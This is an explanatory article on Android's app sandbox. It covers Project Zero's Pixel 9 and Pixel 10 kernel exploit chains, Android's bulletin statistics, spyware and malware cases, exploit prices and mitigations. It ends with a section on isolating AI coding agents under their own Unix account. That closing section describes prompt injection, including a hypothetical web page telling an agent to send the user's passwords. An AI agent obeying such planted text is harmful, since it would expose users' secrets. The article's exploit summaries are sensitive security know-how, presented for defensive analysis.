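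Some other phones, such as Samsung's Galaxy S25, load the kernel at a random physical address, but the fixed view weakens them too. Jenkins wrote a program that took up about 5 gigabytes of memory on a Galaxy S23 and ran it 100 times, restarting the phone between runs. The program got some of the same pieces of physical memory every time, so an attacker could place data at an address that the kernel would also use. Jenkins reported the fixed view to the Linux developers and the fixed loading address to Google's Pixel team. Both replied that the behavior was intended. Project Zero estimates that working randomization would have added about six weeks to the exploit's development, and says the team might then have given up on the bug.

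Once Jenkins could read and write the kernel's memory freely, he needed two changes. He changed a value so that SELinux recorded violations instead of blocking them, and he gave a new process the credentials of init, so that it ran as root. The phone kept working, apart from occasional crashes, for example when he turned the wifi on or off. As a demonstration, the exploit took a photo and sent it to another computer.

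### What the chain cost, and a second one for the Pixel 10

Google Project Zero followed with an exploit chain for the Pixel 10 in May 2026. The team reused most of the Dolby exploit, mainly updating the memory locations for the new phone. The chain works only on phones without the January 2026 decoder patch.

The Pixel 10 has no BigWave driver, so the second half of the chain needed a new bug. Jenkins and Horn looked at the driver for the new phone's video chip, which appeared to come from the same developers as BigWave's. The driver lets a process map the chip's controls into its own memory, so that it can operate the chip directly. It didn't check how much memory the process asked for, so a process could also map the memory beyond the controls, including the entire kernel. The kernel always sits at the same physical address on a Pixel, so the researchers knew exactly where to find it.

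| Bug | Time to find it | Time to write the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Dolby decoder, both phones | Under 2 days, after about 3 weeks of preparation | 8 person-weeks on the Pixel 9 |
| BigWave driver, Pixel 9 | Under 1 day, after about 4 weeks spent building a tool to analyze drivers | 3 weeks for a basic version |
| Video driver, Pixel 10 | 2 hours | Under 1 day |

The two exploits for the Pixel 9 took about 11 weeks of work. Google had documented two protections, a seccomp filter and address randomization, but on this phone the filter was missing and the randomization didn't work. Project Zero estimates that together they would have added about 10 weeks to the work, but they would not have fixed either vulnerability.

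The three researchers behind these figures were specialists who already knew Android well and could ask one another for help. The totals also leave out the time the team spent reviewing other audio decoders first, with mixed results. The Dolby bug was unusually useful to an attacker because it let the exploit both overwrite memory and copy data it couldn't otherwise read. However, a company that sells exploits would spread the preparation over many targets. Jenkins had Gemini, Google's AI model, write some routine supporting code, which took four or five attempts to get right. Project Zero concluded that many attackers already have the means to build such a chain.

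The video driver's bug was a missing size check, the same sort of omission that Vander Stoep had found in wifi drivers a decade earlier, so it is hard to excuse as bad luck. Five lines of code were enough to read and write the whole kernel. The difficulty of exploiting BigWave is therefore a poor guide to how hard the next driver will be to exploit, and the protection of every app on the phone depended on the weakest driver.

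Both chains began in a media process, so they don't show that a hostile app could have done the same directly. Ordinary apps couldn't open the BigWave driver, for instance, so an app would first have had to take over the media process, as the audio message did. That may well have been possible, since apps also ask Android to decode audio, but Project Zero didn't demonstrate it. The closest equivalent for an app is the graphics driver, which it can reach directly.

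The chains show that an attacker can defeat the isolation between apps without installing an app. Alice would still have received the message if she had refused every unknown download and permission request.

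## How often has the sandbox been broken in practice?

Project Zero's two Pixel exploit chains used three vulnerabilities. Google has patched all three, and nobody has reported an attack that used them. News coverage often confuses the number of bugs fixed with the number exploited or the number of victims. Google's December 2025 monthly bulletin listed 107 vulnerabilities, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Releases Patches for Android Zero-Day Flaws Exploited in the Wild* described all 107 as zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that attackers exploit before a fix is available. Google had marked two of them as possibly exploited and gave no number of victims.

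### Vulnerabilities fixed

In most months Google publishes a bulletin of vulnerabilities that phone makers must fix before they can claim that month's patch date. The number of vulnerabilities listed varies greatly across the 2026 bulletins.

| Month in 2026 | Vulnerabilities listed | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|
| March | 129 at release, 111 after revisions | Android, the kernel and chip makers' code |
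| May | 1 | A single entry |
| June | 124 or 119 | Android, the kernel and chip makers' code |
| July and August | No list published | |
| September | 180 | Android, the kernel and chip makers' code |
| October | 25 | Android only |
| November | 216 or 215 | Android, the kernel and chip makers' code |
| December | 85 | Android 17 QPR2, a quarterly release |

A single month's total depends on who counted and when. CyberScoop reported 129 fixes for March. Google then revised the list several times, and the Android Open Source Project's copy from mid-April has 111 distinct entries. For June, The Tech Outlook's *Google's June 2026 security bulletin* (2026) gives 124, while *Android Security Patch Levels*, an independent page that compiles Google's bulletins, gives 119. The May figure comes from Appaloosa's *Android May 2026 patch level* (2026).

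Most reports on Android's November security update, including Clubic's *Android : Google corrige 216 failles de sécurité, dont 23 vulnérabilités critiques* (2026), count 216 flaws. Centrum.cz's *Google opravil v Androidu přes 200 bezpečnostních děr najednou* (2026) counts 215. The difference is probably an entry for the Android Runtime, the software that runs apps' code. The Ukrainian news site Focus counts that entry alongside 65 for the Framework and 53 for the System component.

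*Android 17 update fixes flaws that require no user interaction* (Arntz, 2026) explains that the December figure comes from notes Google published on December 1 for a quarterly release. The figure may not match a regular monthly bulletin. *Pixel Update* (GoogleWatchBlog, 2026) reports that the regular December security update was still pending when Google released that month's fixes for its own phones.

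Google sorts vulnerabilities into four types: remote code execution, privilege escalation (which it calls elevation of privilege), information disclosure and denial of service. In the revised March list, 43 of the 61 entries with a stated type, or about 70 percent, are privilege escalation. The share was about 59 percent in both June and December. *Android Security Patch Levels* counted 40 of 68 in June, and Infobae's *Google corrige 314 fallas de seguridad en Android y Chrome* (2026) reports 50 of 85 in December.

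These shares leave out the chip makers' entries, which have no type listed. In March those made up 50 of the 111 entries and included bugs in graphics drivers, which every app can reach. The count of privilege escalations may therefore miss the ones most useful for escaping the sandbox.

Google's "local privilege escalation" label also covers much more than sandbox escapes. It includes a June bug involving a misleading screen, according to Google's description as reproduced by GCVE. It also includes another bug recorded by GCVE, which let an app open a screen from the background but only if the user took some action. Neither sounds like a way to read the diary app's files. A March entry reproduced by CIRCL does describe a way to read other apps' files, in which a hostile app could insert its own instructions into a database query. That bug was a real failure of isolation, and it worked without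 attacking the kernel.

Kernel entries need the same care, because nine of the 14 in the March list are in the code that separates virtual machines rather than apps.

### Why a monthly total says little about the sandbox

No phone has all the bugs in a bulletin, because some are in components from competing chipmakers. The March list has 20 entries for MediaTek's components, 15 for Qualcomm's and seven for Unisoc's. Google also rates a bug's severity by what it could do if an attacker had already bypassed Android's protections, or if someone had switched them off for development, so a "critical" rating doesn't measure how well those protections work.

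The totals also follow Google's publishing schedule. July 2025 was the first month in a decade with no fixes, according to SecurityWeek's *Android Update Patches Critical Remote Code Execution Flaw* (2025). November 2025 had two fixes, and December had 107. The next large lists came in March, June and September 2026, which suggests that Google was saving most fixes for one month in each quarter, although November 2026 did not fit that pattern.

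Google prepares some patches months before it announces them, and GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, installs them early. According to *Android Security Patch Levels*, 77 of the 215 vulnerabilities in the November bulletin were already on GrapheneOS's list of early fixes on October 21. By September, that list covered patches that Google planned to announce as late as March 2027.

Annual totals smooth out the schedule but aren't much more informative. stack.watch's *Google Android Mobile operating system*, an automated tally of public vulnerability records, lists 1,214 for 2023, 831 for 2024, 460 for 2025 and 956 for 2026 up to mid-November. The sandbox's design barely changed in those years, so it can't have more than doubled in strength by 2025 and then lost most of the gain. A rise in fixes can come from more mistakes, more people looking for them or a change in which flaws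 are given an identifying number.

### Vulnerabilities exploited

When Google has evidence of an attack, it usually writes that a vulnerability "may be under limited, targeted exploitation". It has applied this wording to at least three vulnerabilities in 2026:

- CVE-2026-21385, in Qualcomm's display software, in March
- CVE-2025-48595, the Framework bug described earlier, in June
- CVE-2026-58704, in the cellular modem of Google's Pixel phones, in September

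An attacker has to be physically near the phone to use the third, so it is weak evidence of what an installed app can do. Google also announced it in a separate Pixel bulletin. Excluding it leaves two flagged vulnerabilities out of about 650 in the March to November Android bulletins for which the table has totals, or roughly one in 300. This counts only what Google knew about and chose to flag at publication.

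The Qualcomm case shows how little information can accompany such a flag. Help Net Security's *Android's March 2026 security patch fixes over 100 flaws* (2026) reports that Google's bulletin mentioned signs of exploitation and rated the bug "high", the level below "critical". Qualcomm thanked Google's Threat Analysis Group for how it disclosed the bug and said phone makers had received fixes in January. Qualcomm wouldn't tell CyberScoop how many victims there were, when the attacks began or what happened in the ten weeks between the report and the public announcement. A Google spokesperson told CyberScoop that Qualcomm had marked the bug as exploited and that Google had no access to the exploit reports.

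More broadly, Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks government hackers and spyware sellers and now includes the Threat Analysis Group, has counted 16 vulnerabilities in Android drivers that attackers have exploited since 2023. That is a handful a year, compared with hundreds of fixes. The count leaves out bugs in Framework and other services, such as CVE-2025-48595. Drivers seem to account for much of the known exploitation. In its review for 2023, Google attributed four of five Android device compromises to graphics drivers and one to the core Linux kernel.

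The group also publishes an annual review of zero-days in all kinds of products. The 2025 review counted 90, of which 15 were in mobile operating systems (including iOS), up from nine in 2024. An attack on a modern phone often needs several vulnerabilities, so one spyware product can account for three or more entries, and one exploit can be used in many attacks. The review can show that exploitation continues and which components attackers favor, but not how many phones they broke into.

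### Who uses the exploits

Companies that sell spyware to governments appear repeatedly in the public cases. In its 2025 review, Google Threat Intelligence Group for the first time attributed more zero-days to these vendors than to state-run espionage groups. Spyware vendors also exploited a flaw in Arm's graphics driver that Google patched in June 2023, according to SecurityWeek's *Android's June 2023 Security Update Patches Exploited Arm GPU Vulnerability* (2023).

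Jenkins (2023) analyzed the last stage of an attack on Samsung phones that Google had discovered in December 2022. The earlier stages got into Samsung's browser, partly through a bug that Chrome had already fixed but Samsung's browser hadn't. The last stage used two zero-days, one in the kernel's sound code and one in the Mali graphics driver, to read and write the kernel's memory.

Police forces also buy exploits, often for phones in their possession. Amnesty International examined the phone of a student activist in Serbia and found that someone had unlocked it with a tool made by Cellebrite, an Israeli company that sells equipment for extracting data from phones. The tool imitated USB devices to exploit bugs in the kernel's drivers. According to CyberInsider, the attackers gained root access and tried to install spyware. Cellebrite sells its equipment for criminal investigations, so tools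 sold for a legitimate purpose can also be used in attacks like this.

Journalists, activists and politicians are the best-known targets. *Android Security Patch Levels* advises them to treat Google's phrase "limited, targeted" as a sign of probable commercial spyware and to update at once. That is a reasonable precaution, but Google's bulletins don't name the attacker, and criminals can use the same bugs.

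### Mass malware that broke the sandbox

Nobody publishes a total for how many people's phones attackers have taken over by escaping the sandbox. The best figures come from security companies and Google, and each covers a single family of malware.

DroidDream, discovered in March 2011, hid in ordinary-looking apps in Google's app store, then called Android Market. It used RageAgainstTheCage, the exploit against the debugging service described earlier, and a second exploit to become root. It could then install more software without asking the user. Google found 58 malicious apps, downloaded to about 260,000 devices, and removed them remotely. The exploits didn't work on the newest Android versions, so DroidDream probably rooted fewer devices than that.

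Later outbreaks were larger. CopyCat, which the security company Check Point described in 2017, infected about 14 million devices and rooted about 8 million. It mostly used old exploits against Android 5 and earlier. Its operators made money by showing ads and claiming credit for app installations. Check Point based its figures on data from the operators' servers, so they are better evidence than download counts.

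ZNIU appeared the same year and was much smaller. The security company Trend Micro found more than 1,200 malicious apps and, counting only the infections it could see, over 5,000 affected users in more than 40 countries, mainly China and India. ZNIU rooted phones with Dirty COW, which had been public for about a year, then used text messages to charge payments to the owner's phone account.

Malware that roots phones has become less common but hasn't disappeared. In 2021 the company Lookout reported AbstractEmu, a group of 19 apps, seven of which could root phones. One had over 10,000 downloads on Google Play. In 2026 McAfee described NoVoice, which was in more than 50 Google Play apps with at least 2.3 million downloads in total. NoVoice tried exploits for bugs that had been patched by 2021. The download figure is an upper limit on the number of phones rooted, because an up-to-date phone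 would have resisted those exploits. McAfee didn't say how many phones NoVoice had rooted.

These cases suggest that criminals can afford old exploits and have little reason to use new ones. If an app with millions of downloads used a zero-day, security researchers would soon find it and Google would patch it. The same zero-day may keep working for years if a spyware company uses it on only a few dozen people.

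### What most harmful apps do instead

In its last detailed annual review, for 2018, Google reported that 0.45 percent of Android devices running its scanner, Play Protect, had installed at least one "potentially harmful application", its term for malicious software, down from 0.56 percent the year before. The rate was 0.08 percent for devices that installed apps only from Google Play and 0.68 percent for those that also used other sources.

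0.45 percent of two billion devices is about nine million. However, Google's category is broad. It includes apps that send expensive text messages, fake clicks on advertisements or steal passwords, and most of them stay in their sandbox.

Google's more recent figures count apps, not affected devices. Play Protect identified more than 13 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play in 2024 and more than 27 million in 2025. Criminals repackage the same program thousands of times to evade detection, so these totals reflect how they distribute malware more than how many people it harms. Google hasn't said how many of those apps contained a root exploit.

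Root exploits have declined in mass malware, plausibly because banking trojans such as Anatsa work even on fully patched phones. A root exploit works on only some phone models and Android versions, may crash the phone, and stops working when the owner installs an update. The sandbox probably contributed to the decline by making root access harder to get, but some of the criminals who gave up on root found that they could steal money without it.

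Targeted attacks have far fewer known victims. In 2017 Google described Chrysaor, spyware that used known root exploits to break the sandbox. Google believed it was related to NSO Group's Pegasus, and found it on fewer than three dozen of the 1.4 billion devices it was checking. In January 2025 WhatsApp said that about 90 users, including journalists, had been targets of spyware from Paragon. The University of Toronto's Citizen Lab reported that on Android the spyware first ran inside WhatsApp and then escaped the sandbox to get into other apps.

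### What an exploit costs

Exploit prices give a rough idea of how hard the sandbox is to break. Brokers buy exploits from researchers and resell them, mainly to governments, and some advertise what they will pay. Google also pays for exploits so it can fix the bugs.

| Buyer | Year | Highest advertised payment | For |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zerodium, a US broker | 2019 | $200,000 | Going from an app's rights to root or the kernel, on Android or iOS |
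| Zerodium | 2019 | $2.5 million | Taking over an Android phone without any action by its owner, and surviving a restart |
| Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates | 2024 | $5 million | A zero-click exploit chain for Android |
| Operation Zero, a Russian broker | 2023 | $20 million | A complete exploit chain for Android or iOS |
| Google | 2019 | $1 million | Running code on the Pixel's security chip through a complete chain that survives a restart |

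Zerodium's $200,000 is the closest of these to a price for breaking the app sandbox alone. The other sums also cover getting into the phone remotely, and Zerodium's and Google's cover staying there too. An attacker who can persuade someone to install an app doesn't need the remote part. Zerodium's price for escaping the sandbox was less than a tenth of its price for the whole attack.

Advertised prices are also marketing. A broker can offer $20 million for something it never expects to buy, and few sellers disclose what they received. The largest reward Google had announced for Android by 2022 was $605,000, for a chain of five vulnerabilities. Prices also rise when more customers want an exploit or when one wants exclusive access. Project Zero's Pixel 9 exploits took 11 weeks of work, and $5 million would pay for far more than that. Offers have risen since 2019, which fits with phones becoming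 harder to attack but could also mean that governments have more money to spend.

### How far the evidence goes

All the exploitation counts are minimums. An attacker who controls the kernel can delete traces and hide programs from anything running above it. The sandbox makes hiding easier because it also confines security apps. Researchers usually find Android spyware by examining the phones of suspected victims by hand or by tracing the vendor's servers. They start with people who already have reason to worry, so the known victims are mostly activists and journalists. Business executives or officials whose governments prefer silence could be missing from the record.

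The way exploits are disclosed leaves further gaps in the record. For two months in the summer of 2026, the Android bulletins had no list where Google could mark a bug as exploited. Chip makers decide what to say about their own products, as Qualcomm did. The US catalog of exploited vulnerabilities depends on the same reports, so a vulnerability that appears in both a bulletin and the catalog has usually been confirmed only once. CISA added the two flagged bugs from December 2025 to the catalog the day after Google's bulletin, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security.

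Mass malware is easier to count because its operators need many phones. Infected phones contact the same servers, show the same advertisements and generate complaints, and Play Protect scans a large share of the world's Android devices. If a root exploit were working on tens of millions of up-to-date phones, somebody would very probably notice. No such report has appeared since the mid-2010s, which is reasonably good evidence that ordinary criminals can't routinely break the sandbox on a current phone.

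This evidence is much weaker for owners of old phones. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026) cites estimates that Android has nearly four billion users and that 43.6 percent of active devices run versions Google no longer patches. If those figures are roughly right, more than 1.5 billion devices are exposed to public exploits, so NoVoice's operators could still consider bugs from 2016 worth trying.

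An average over billions of devices doesn't measure the risk to people whom a government wants to watch, because buyers of spyware choose their targets one at a time. The public record shows that their tools have repeatedly escaped the sandbox on phones from several manufacturers. It doesn't show how often such attacks fail, because failed attempts rarely leave evidence for researchers to find.

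## Why do kernel holes persist, and what reduces them?

Google has worked for more than a decade to keep apps away from kernel bugs, but attackers still find ones they can use. One reason is the size of the kernel, whose source passed 40 million lines in 2025. A phone runs only part of that code, but all its apps rely on the same running copy. Another reason is that nearly all of the kernel is written in C, which leaves programmers to make sure that their code writes only to memory it has reserved and stops using memory it has freed. Many of the escapes described earlier began with one of these two mistakes.

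Chip makers then add their drivers. Google has estimated that before it reorganized Android's kernel, up to half of a device's kernel code came from outside both the main Linux project and Android's common version of it. Fewer outsiders read that code, and much of it is new. Vander Stoep and a colleague reported in 2024 that five-year-old code had 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code, because people gradually find and fix the mistakes. When a phone maker switches to a new video chip, that process starts again with a new driver.

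When Google Project Zero reported bugs in the Pixel 9's BigWave driver, it hoped the developers would check their other drivers for obvious problems. Five months later, it found the missing size check in the Pixel 10's video driver.

### From a report to a phone

After someone reports a kernel bug, the company responsible for that code writes a fix. The phone maker then has to fit the fix into its own version of the system, test it and send it to each model. According to Google's *Security updates and resources*, any bug in the kernel or the Framework needs an update from each manufacturer. Carriers may test the update first, as they do for Google's own Pixels.

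Phones can keep a kernel bug long after Linux's developers have fixed it. They fixed CVE-2019-2215, the Binder bug, in early 2018, but the fix had no CVE number and never appeared in an Android bulletin. Phones such as the Pixel 2 therefore still had the bug when Project Zero learned of attacks in autumn 2019. Linux's developers now issue CVE numbers for their own fixes, but delays remain. Android's March 2026 bulletin includes CVE-2024-43859, a critical file system bug that Linux's developers had fixed in 2024. Phones whose makers had adopted newer kernel revisions would already have had that fix.

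Project Zero published the dates for the three bugs in its Pixel exploit chains.

| Bug | Reported | Google's first rating | Fixed on Pixel phones | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolby decoder | June 26, 2025 | Moderate | January 5, 2026 | 193 |
| BigWave driver, Pixel 9 | June 20, 2025 | Moderate | January 6, 2026 | 200 |
| Video driver, Pixel 10 | November 24, 2025 | High | February 2026 | 71 |

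Samsung was the first phone maker to fix the Dolby bug, on November 12, 139 days after the report. Pixels got the fix 54 days later. Project Zero had published the bug on October 15 under its usual disclosure policy, so the flaw was public for 82 days before Pixels were fixed.

Dolby caused part of the delay. The Pixel team told Project Zero that it didn't receive a repaired decoder until October 8, although ChromeOS, Google's laptop system, had begun to get one on September 18. But Google then took 89 days to ship the fix to Pixels. The BigWave bug, which Project Zero had reported directly to the Pixel team, was public for 109 days before the fix arrived.

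A published fix also helps attackers, because they can compare the old code with the new to find the mistake. Cybernews warns that attackers using AI can do this relatively quickly once Google releases the source code, which it does within 48 hours of a bulletin like November's. Phones that get updates late stay exposed until the fix is installed.

### How the ratings slowed the fixes

Google rates vulnerabilities from Low to Critical, and the rating affects how soon a fix appears. The March 2026 bulletin, for example, listed only bugs rated High or Critical.

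For a remote attack, the rating depends on the rights of the process in which the attacker can run code. Under the rules when Project Zero reported the Dolby bug, the rating was Critical for a privileged process, High for a process with an ordinary app's rights, and Moderate for a "constrained" process, which has only minimal rights. The process that decodes media is constrained, so Google rated the Dolby bug Moderate. Samsung rated it Critical.

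A bug that lets an attacker who already has code on the phone take over the kernel is rated High by default. The rating drops one step, to Moderate, if the attack has to start from a privileged process. Project Zero found that Google often lowered the rating in the same way for any bug that an ordinary app couldn't reach directly, even if a constrained process could. BigWave was therefore rated Moderate too.

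Google had treated the media process as having few privileges when it rated the bug that let an attacker in, but as privileged when it rated the bug that let the attacker out. Each bug seemed minor if an attacker didn't have the other.

Such discounts have some justification, because a company with hundreds of bugs to fix has to rank them, and a bug behind a sandbox is harder to exploit than one in front of it. Project Zero accepts that some companies prioritize the entry points and others prioritize the sandbox around them, and it sees advantages in both approaches. But it argues that a company has to prioritize at least one bug in a chain, and here Google prioritized neither bug.

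Dolby discounted the bug in a similar way. Its advisory said the risk might increase if an attacker combined the bug with other known Pixel vulnerabilities. Project Zero replied that almost every modern attack needs a second bug to escape a confined process. It had also told Dolby of strong evidence that exploit sellers have kernel bugs for most Android devices. In its view, suppliers such as Dolby rely on the platform to limit the damage from their bugs, and Android relies too heavily on its suppliers' code being free of bugs.

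Google later raised BigWave's rating to High, in September 2025, the day before Project Zero published the bug. It also told Project Zero that it would rate future bugs like Dolby's as Critical, although its public rules still had the old rating in early January 2026. The Pixel 10 driver bug had the same effect as BigWave's and was rated High from the start. Jenkins, who reported it, wrote that it was the first Android driver bug he had reported to be patched within 90 days. That is a real improvement, but it is one bug, reported by a well-known team inside Google.

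Google's monthly bulletins now carry only "high-risk" fixes, and most others wait for a quarterly bulletin, according to several unnamed sources cited in Android Authority's *Google wants to make Android phones safer* (2025). This explains the empty months in the summer of 2026. "High-risk" covers bugs that attackers are using or that belong to a known exploit chain, whatever their formal rating. The Dolby and BigWave bugs would presumably have qualified once Project Zero had combined them.

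This is meant to give manufacturers less to test each month, since many promise only quarterly updates for their cheaper phones. But manufacturers now learn of the quarterly fixes several months ahead, so a leak would give attackers more time to use the details. Tens of thousands of engineers at dozens of companies can see the advance bulletins, though Android Authority calls the risk hypothetical.

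### Phones that get no fixes

The November 2026 bulletin covers Android 14 to 17. Cybernews reports that 43.6 percent of devices run older versions. *Android 17 is barely making a dent* (Sharma, 2026) traces that figure to Google's data, which the German site heise took from Android Studio, Google's software for app developers.

International Business Times' *Android 17 Stuck on Just 1% of Phones Four Months After Launch* gives shares, as of October 19, of 15.3 percent for Android 14, 14.7 percent for Android 15, 25.4 percent for Android 16 and 1 percent for Android 17. These total 56.4 percent, leaving 43.6 percent on other versions, including 11.8 percent on Android 13 and more than 10 percent on Android 11, which is six years old.

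Google counts devices that connected to its Play Store during one week, so the figures leave out phones without Google's services, including many sold in China. The 43.6 percent therefore doesn't strictly apply to the estimate of nearly four billion Android users. The figure is also based on Android versions, which are an imperfect guide to which phones have been repaired. Some manufacturers may still patch Android 13 themselves, while a budget phone on Android 14 may be past its maker's promised update period. Cybernews notes that such phones might never get the November fixes. The date of each phone's last security patch would be a better measure, but Android Studio's chart doesn't give it.

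### One core kernel, and parts that Google can replace

Google responded to the many different kernels by building the core kernel itself. Phones that launch with Android 12 or later and Linux 5.10 or later must use this common kernel. Chip makers supply their drivers as separate modules, which connect to it through an interface that Google keeps stable, so a manufacturer can move to a newer core kernel without first merging Google's changes into its own.

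One release, apparently of GrapheneOS, moved phones on three different Linux versions to the newest revision of the common kernel, according to release notes reposted on the forum libretechni.ca. A small project would have found that much harder if every model had its own kernel.

The common kernel makes core fixes easier to distribute, but manufacturers still have to send them out. It does little about bad drivers, which still run inside the kernel. The Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 both use it, and Project Zero took over both phones through a driver.

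Google can update some other parts of Android without going through manufacturers or carriers. Since Android 10, Project Mainline has packaged certain system components so that Google can update them through its Play Store. The most severe vulnerability in the March 2026 bulletin was a bug in Android's own media decoders that let a remote attacker run code without any action by the user. Google could send the fix directly to phones with Android 16, the version affected. The Dolby decoder isn't part of Android, so its fix had to go through each manufacturer. Project Zero thinks Google could change this, but only by renegotiating the licenses and taking over responsibility for shipping the decoder.

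Google Play delivers a small share of all fixes. The March bulletin marks 12 of its more than 100 vulnerabilities for delivery this way, and none of those 12 is in the kernel. In November the figure was 17 of 216, according to Focus, which adds that support for Android 10 to 12 is limited. Play updates can therefore fix a decoder or permission screen sooner on an aging phone, but they don't fix its kernel bugs.

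### Writing new code in Rust

Rust is a programming language whose compiler rejects most code that could use freed memory, and whose programs stop if they try to read or write past the end of a block of memory. Languages with such guarantees are called memory-safe. Java is also memory-safe, but unlike Rust it needs a runtime alongside the program, which makes it unsuitable for a kernel.

Google chose to write new low-level code in Rust and leave most of the old C and C++ alone. According to results Vander Stoep has published over several years, memory-safety bugs fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 35 percent in 2022, 24 percent in 2024 and less than 20 percent in 2025. The number of these bugs also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share didn't fall only because people found more bugs of other kinds. The strategy worked without a mass rewrite because the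 newest code is the most error-prone.

By late 2025 Android had about five million lines of Rust, and Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in them, which it fixed before release. Vander Stoep calculated from this that Rust code had about a thousand times fewer such vulnerabilities per line than Android's C and C++. The exact ratio is uncertain because it rests on a single bug, compares new code with code that researchers have been attacking for much longer, and comes from Google's evaluation of its own policy. But even a hundredfold reduction would be a very large improvement.

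These results mostly concern Android's own system software. Rust has only begun to enter the kernel. Android's version of Linux 6.12 was the first with Rust support enabled, and it included Google's first production Rust driver. Google is also working with Arm and the software company Collabora on a Rust graphics driver, which would matter more because every app can reach it.

Rust in the kernel can't be completely safe, because a driver has to deal with hardware and the surrounding C code in ways the compiler can't check. Programmers mark the code that does this as "unsafe". In December 2025 Linux's developers issued the first CVE number for Rust code in the kernel, for a race condition in unsafe code in the new Rust version of the Binder driver. The bug could crash the system.

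Some bugs would also remain if the code were rewritten in Rust. The Pixel 10's video driver let a process map more of the phone's memory than it should have. The Rust compiler has no information about the size of a chip's control area, so it would have caught the mistake only if the Rust interface for mapping memory had required drivers to state that size. The Zygote flaw that let attackers run code under any app's user ID involved no memory error.

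Compilers can add some of the missing checks to C code that nobody is going to rewrite. A compiler option added the check that protected Dolby's decoder on Macs and iPhones, and Project Zero suggests that Dolby use such protection on every platform.

### Memory tagging

Memory tagging, a feature of newer Arm processors, catches many memory errors as they happen. The processor attaches one of 16 labels to each 16-byte piece of memory. When a program reserves memory, the reference it gets back carries the same label. Each time the program uses the reference, the processor compares the two labels and can stop the program if they differ.

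When the program frees the memory, the system changes the label, so a leftover reference no longer matches. An attacker exploiting a use-after-free would then have to guess the new label. A guess is right about one time in 16, which is far less reliable than a good exploit normally is. A wrong guess usually crashes the program, or restarts the phone if it happens in the kernel, and these crashes may draw attention.

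Pixel phones have had the hardware since the Pixel 8 in 2023, but Google Project Zero says it is on only for people who choose Advanced Protection, Android's setting for users at higher risk. Advanced Protection brings other restrictions, such as blocking apps from outside app stores. In December 2026, according to Infobae, Google added options to block the USB port and stop the phone reconnecting to unsecured wifi networks, and a way to pause those protections for three hours. Most people who don't expect an attack probably won't turn all this on.

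Tagging labels take up about 3 percent of the memory they cover, and checking them can slow programs down. Apple accepted these drawbacks when it introduced a similar protection on its new iPhones in 2025. Project Zero argues that Google's choice leaves most Pixel users worse off than they need to be.

The evidence for how memory tagging would affect kernel holes comes mainly from individual bugs. Project Zero expects that Apple's version of tagging would often block an exploit of a kernel bug like BigWave's. According to release notes on libretechni.ca, tagging also caught the Pixel 10's display driver reading past the end of an array when someone connected augmented-reality glasses.

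Tagging wouldn't have stopped the Dolby exploit, though, because the decoder manages its own memory and so doesn't get a fresh label for each block. In 2024, Man Yue Mo, the GitHub researcher who had earlier broken into a Pixel 6, used a bug in the Mali graphics driver to take over a Pixel 8's kernel with tagging switched on. His exploit went through the graphics chip, which reaches memory without the processor's label checks. Tagging therefore helps least with drivers for hardware that can read and write memory by itself.

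### Protected virtual machines

The measures described so far try to make one shared kernel less dangerous. Android can also run some work in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor keeps the virtual machine separate from the rest of the device. On ordinary Linux, the hypervisor is part of the main kernel, so an attacker who controls that kernel can read every virtual machine's memory.

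Android 13 introduced protected virtual machines, which rely on a small hypervisor called pKVM. While the phone starts, pKVM takes over a level of the processor with more authority than the kernel has, which lets it block the kernel from a protected virtual machine's memory. Android can still start and stop the virtual machine, but an attacker who has taken over the kernel shouldn't be able to read what is inside. Google uses one, for example, to compile parts of the system after an update, so that a compromised Android can't tamper with the result.

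The hypervisor contains far less code than the kernel, so there is less to get wrong and less to examine. In August 2025 Google announced that pKVM had achieved the highest level of SESIP, a security certification scheme for connected devices, which includes testing against highly skilled attackers. PiunikaWeb (2025) lists three critical pKVM bugs in that December's Android security bulletin. The March 2026 bulletin had five more, plus a sixth under the heading "Hypervisor". According to Focus, November's bulletin added three, of which two let an attacker gain rights and one leaked information. Google has not flagged any of these bugs as exploited.

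Google rates pKVM bugs more strictly than kernel bugs. Its rules place pKVM among the components that are supposed to withstand a hostile kernel, and any bug that lets an attacker run code in one of those components is Critical. The reduction that lowered BigWave's rating doesn't apply to them either, which makes sense because an attack on pKVM may well start from a kernel the attacker already controls. A critical pKVM bug therefore isn't necessarily easier to exploit than a driver bug with a lower rating.

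The bugs are still mistakes in code whose whole purpose is isolation. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0029* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity agency's catalog, describes one from March that Google rated High. A logic error in the code that sets up a protected virtual machine could corrupt memory and let an attacker already on the phone gain further rights. A run of such bugs may mean that Google is examining new code closely. But even a small hypervisor needs prompt updates, which come through the same manufacturers as the kernel's.

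Protected virtual machines don't yet separate ordinary apps from one another, because Android reserves them for system components. Running every app in its own virtual machine would require an additional kernel and a share of memory for each. The game and the diary app therefore still run on the same Android kernel.

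## Can AI agents be sandboxed the way Android sandboxes apps?

Android's designers had to contain code that nobody had inspected, and people who use AI agents on ordinary computers have a similar problem. An AI agent is a language model that runs commands and uses tools to carry out a task. If Alice asks a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code to fix a bug, it reads and edits the project's files, installs packages from the internet and runs tests. If she starts it from her own account, its commands run with her user ID, so they can open her diary, just as the downloaded game could.

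An agent may do damage by misunderstanding its task or by installing a package that contains malware. It is also open to prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions in text it should treat only as data. For example, a web page could contain an instruction to send the user's passwords to a certain address. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, see little prospect of making language models resist such manipulation soon. They argue that the limits on an agent must hold even if someone has taken control of the model. Android's sandbox is likewise designed to hold even if someone has taken control of an app.

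### Giving an agent its own account

A small Linux tool called agent-as-unix-user copies Android's idea. Its documentation, *A⁴U²* (short for "AI Agent As Another Unix User"), cites Android's practice of giving each app its own user account and proposes the same for coding agents.

Setting it up requires root access once. The tool creates a Linux user for the agent and a group that Alice joins so she can work with the agent's files. It also installs a small program that does roughly what Zygote does on Android. The program starts with root's rights, drops the groups it inherited from Alice and switches to the agent's user ID. It clears almost all environment variables, the settings that programs inherit from whatever started them, because these often include keys and passwords. Alice can then share chosen folders with the agent, read-only or with permission to change them.

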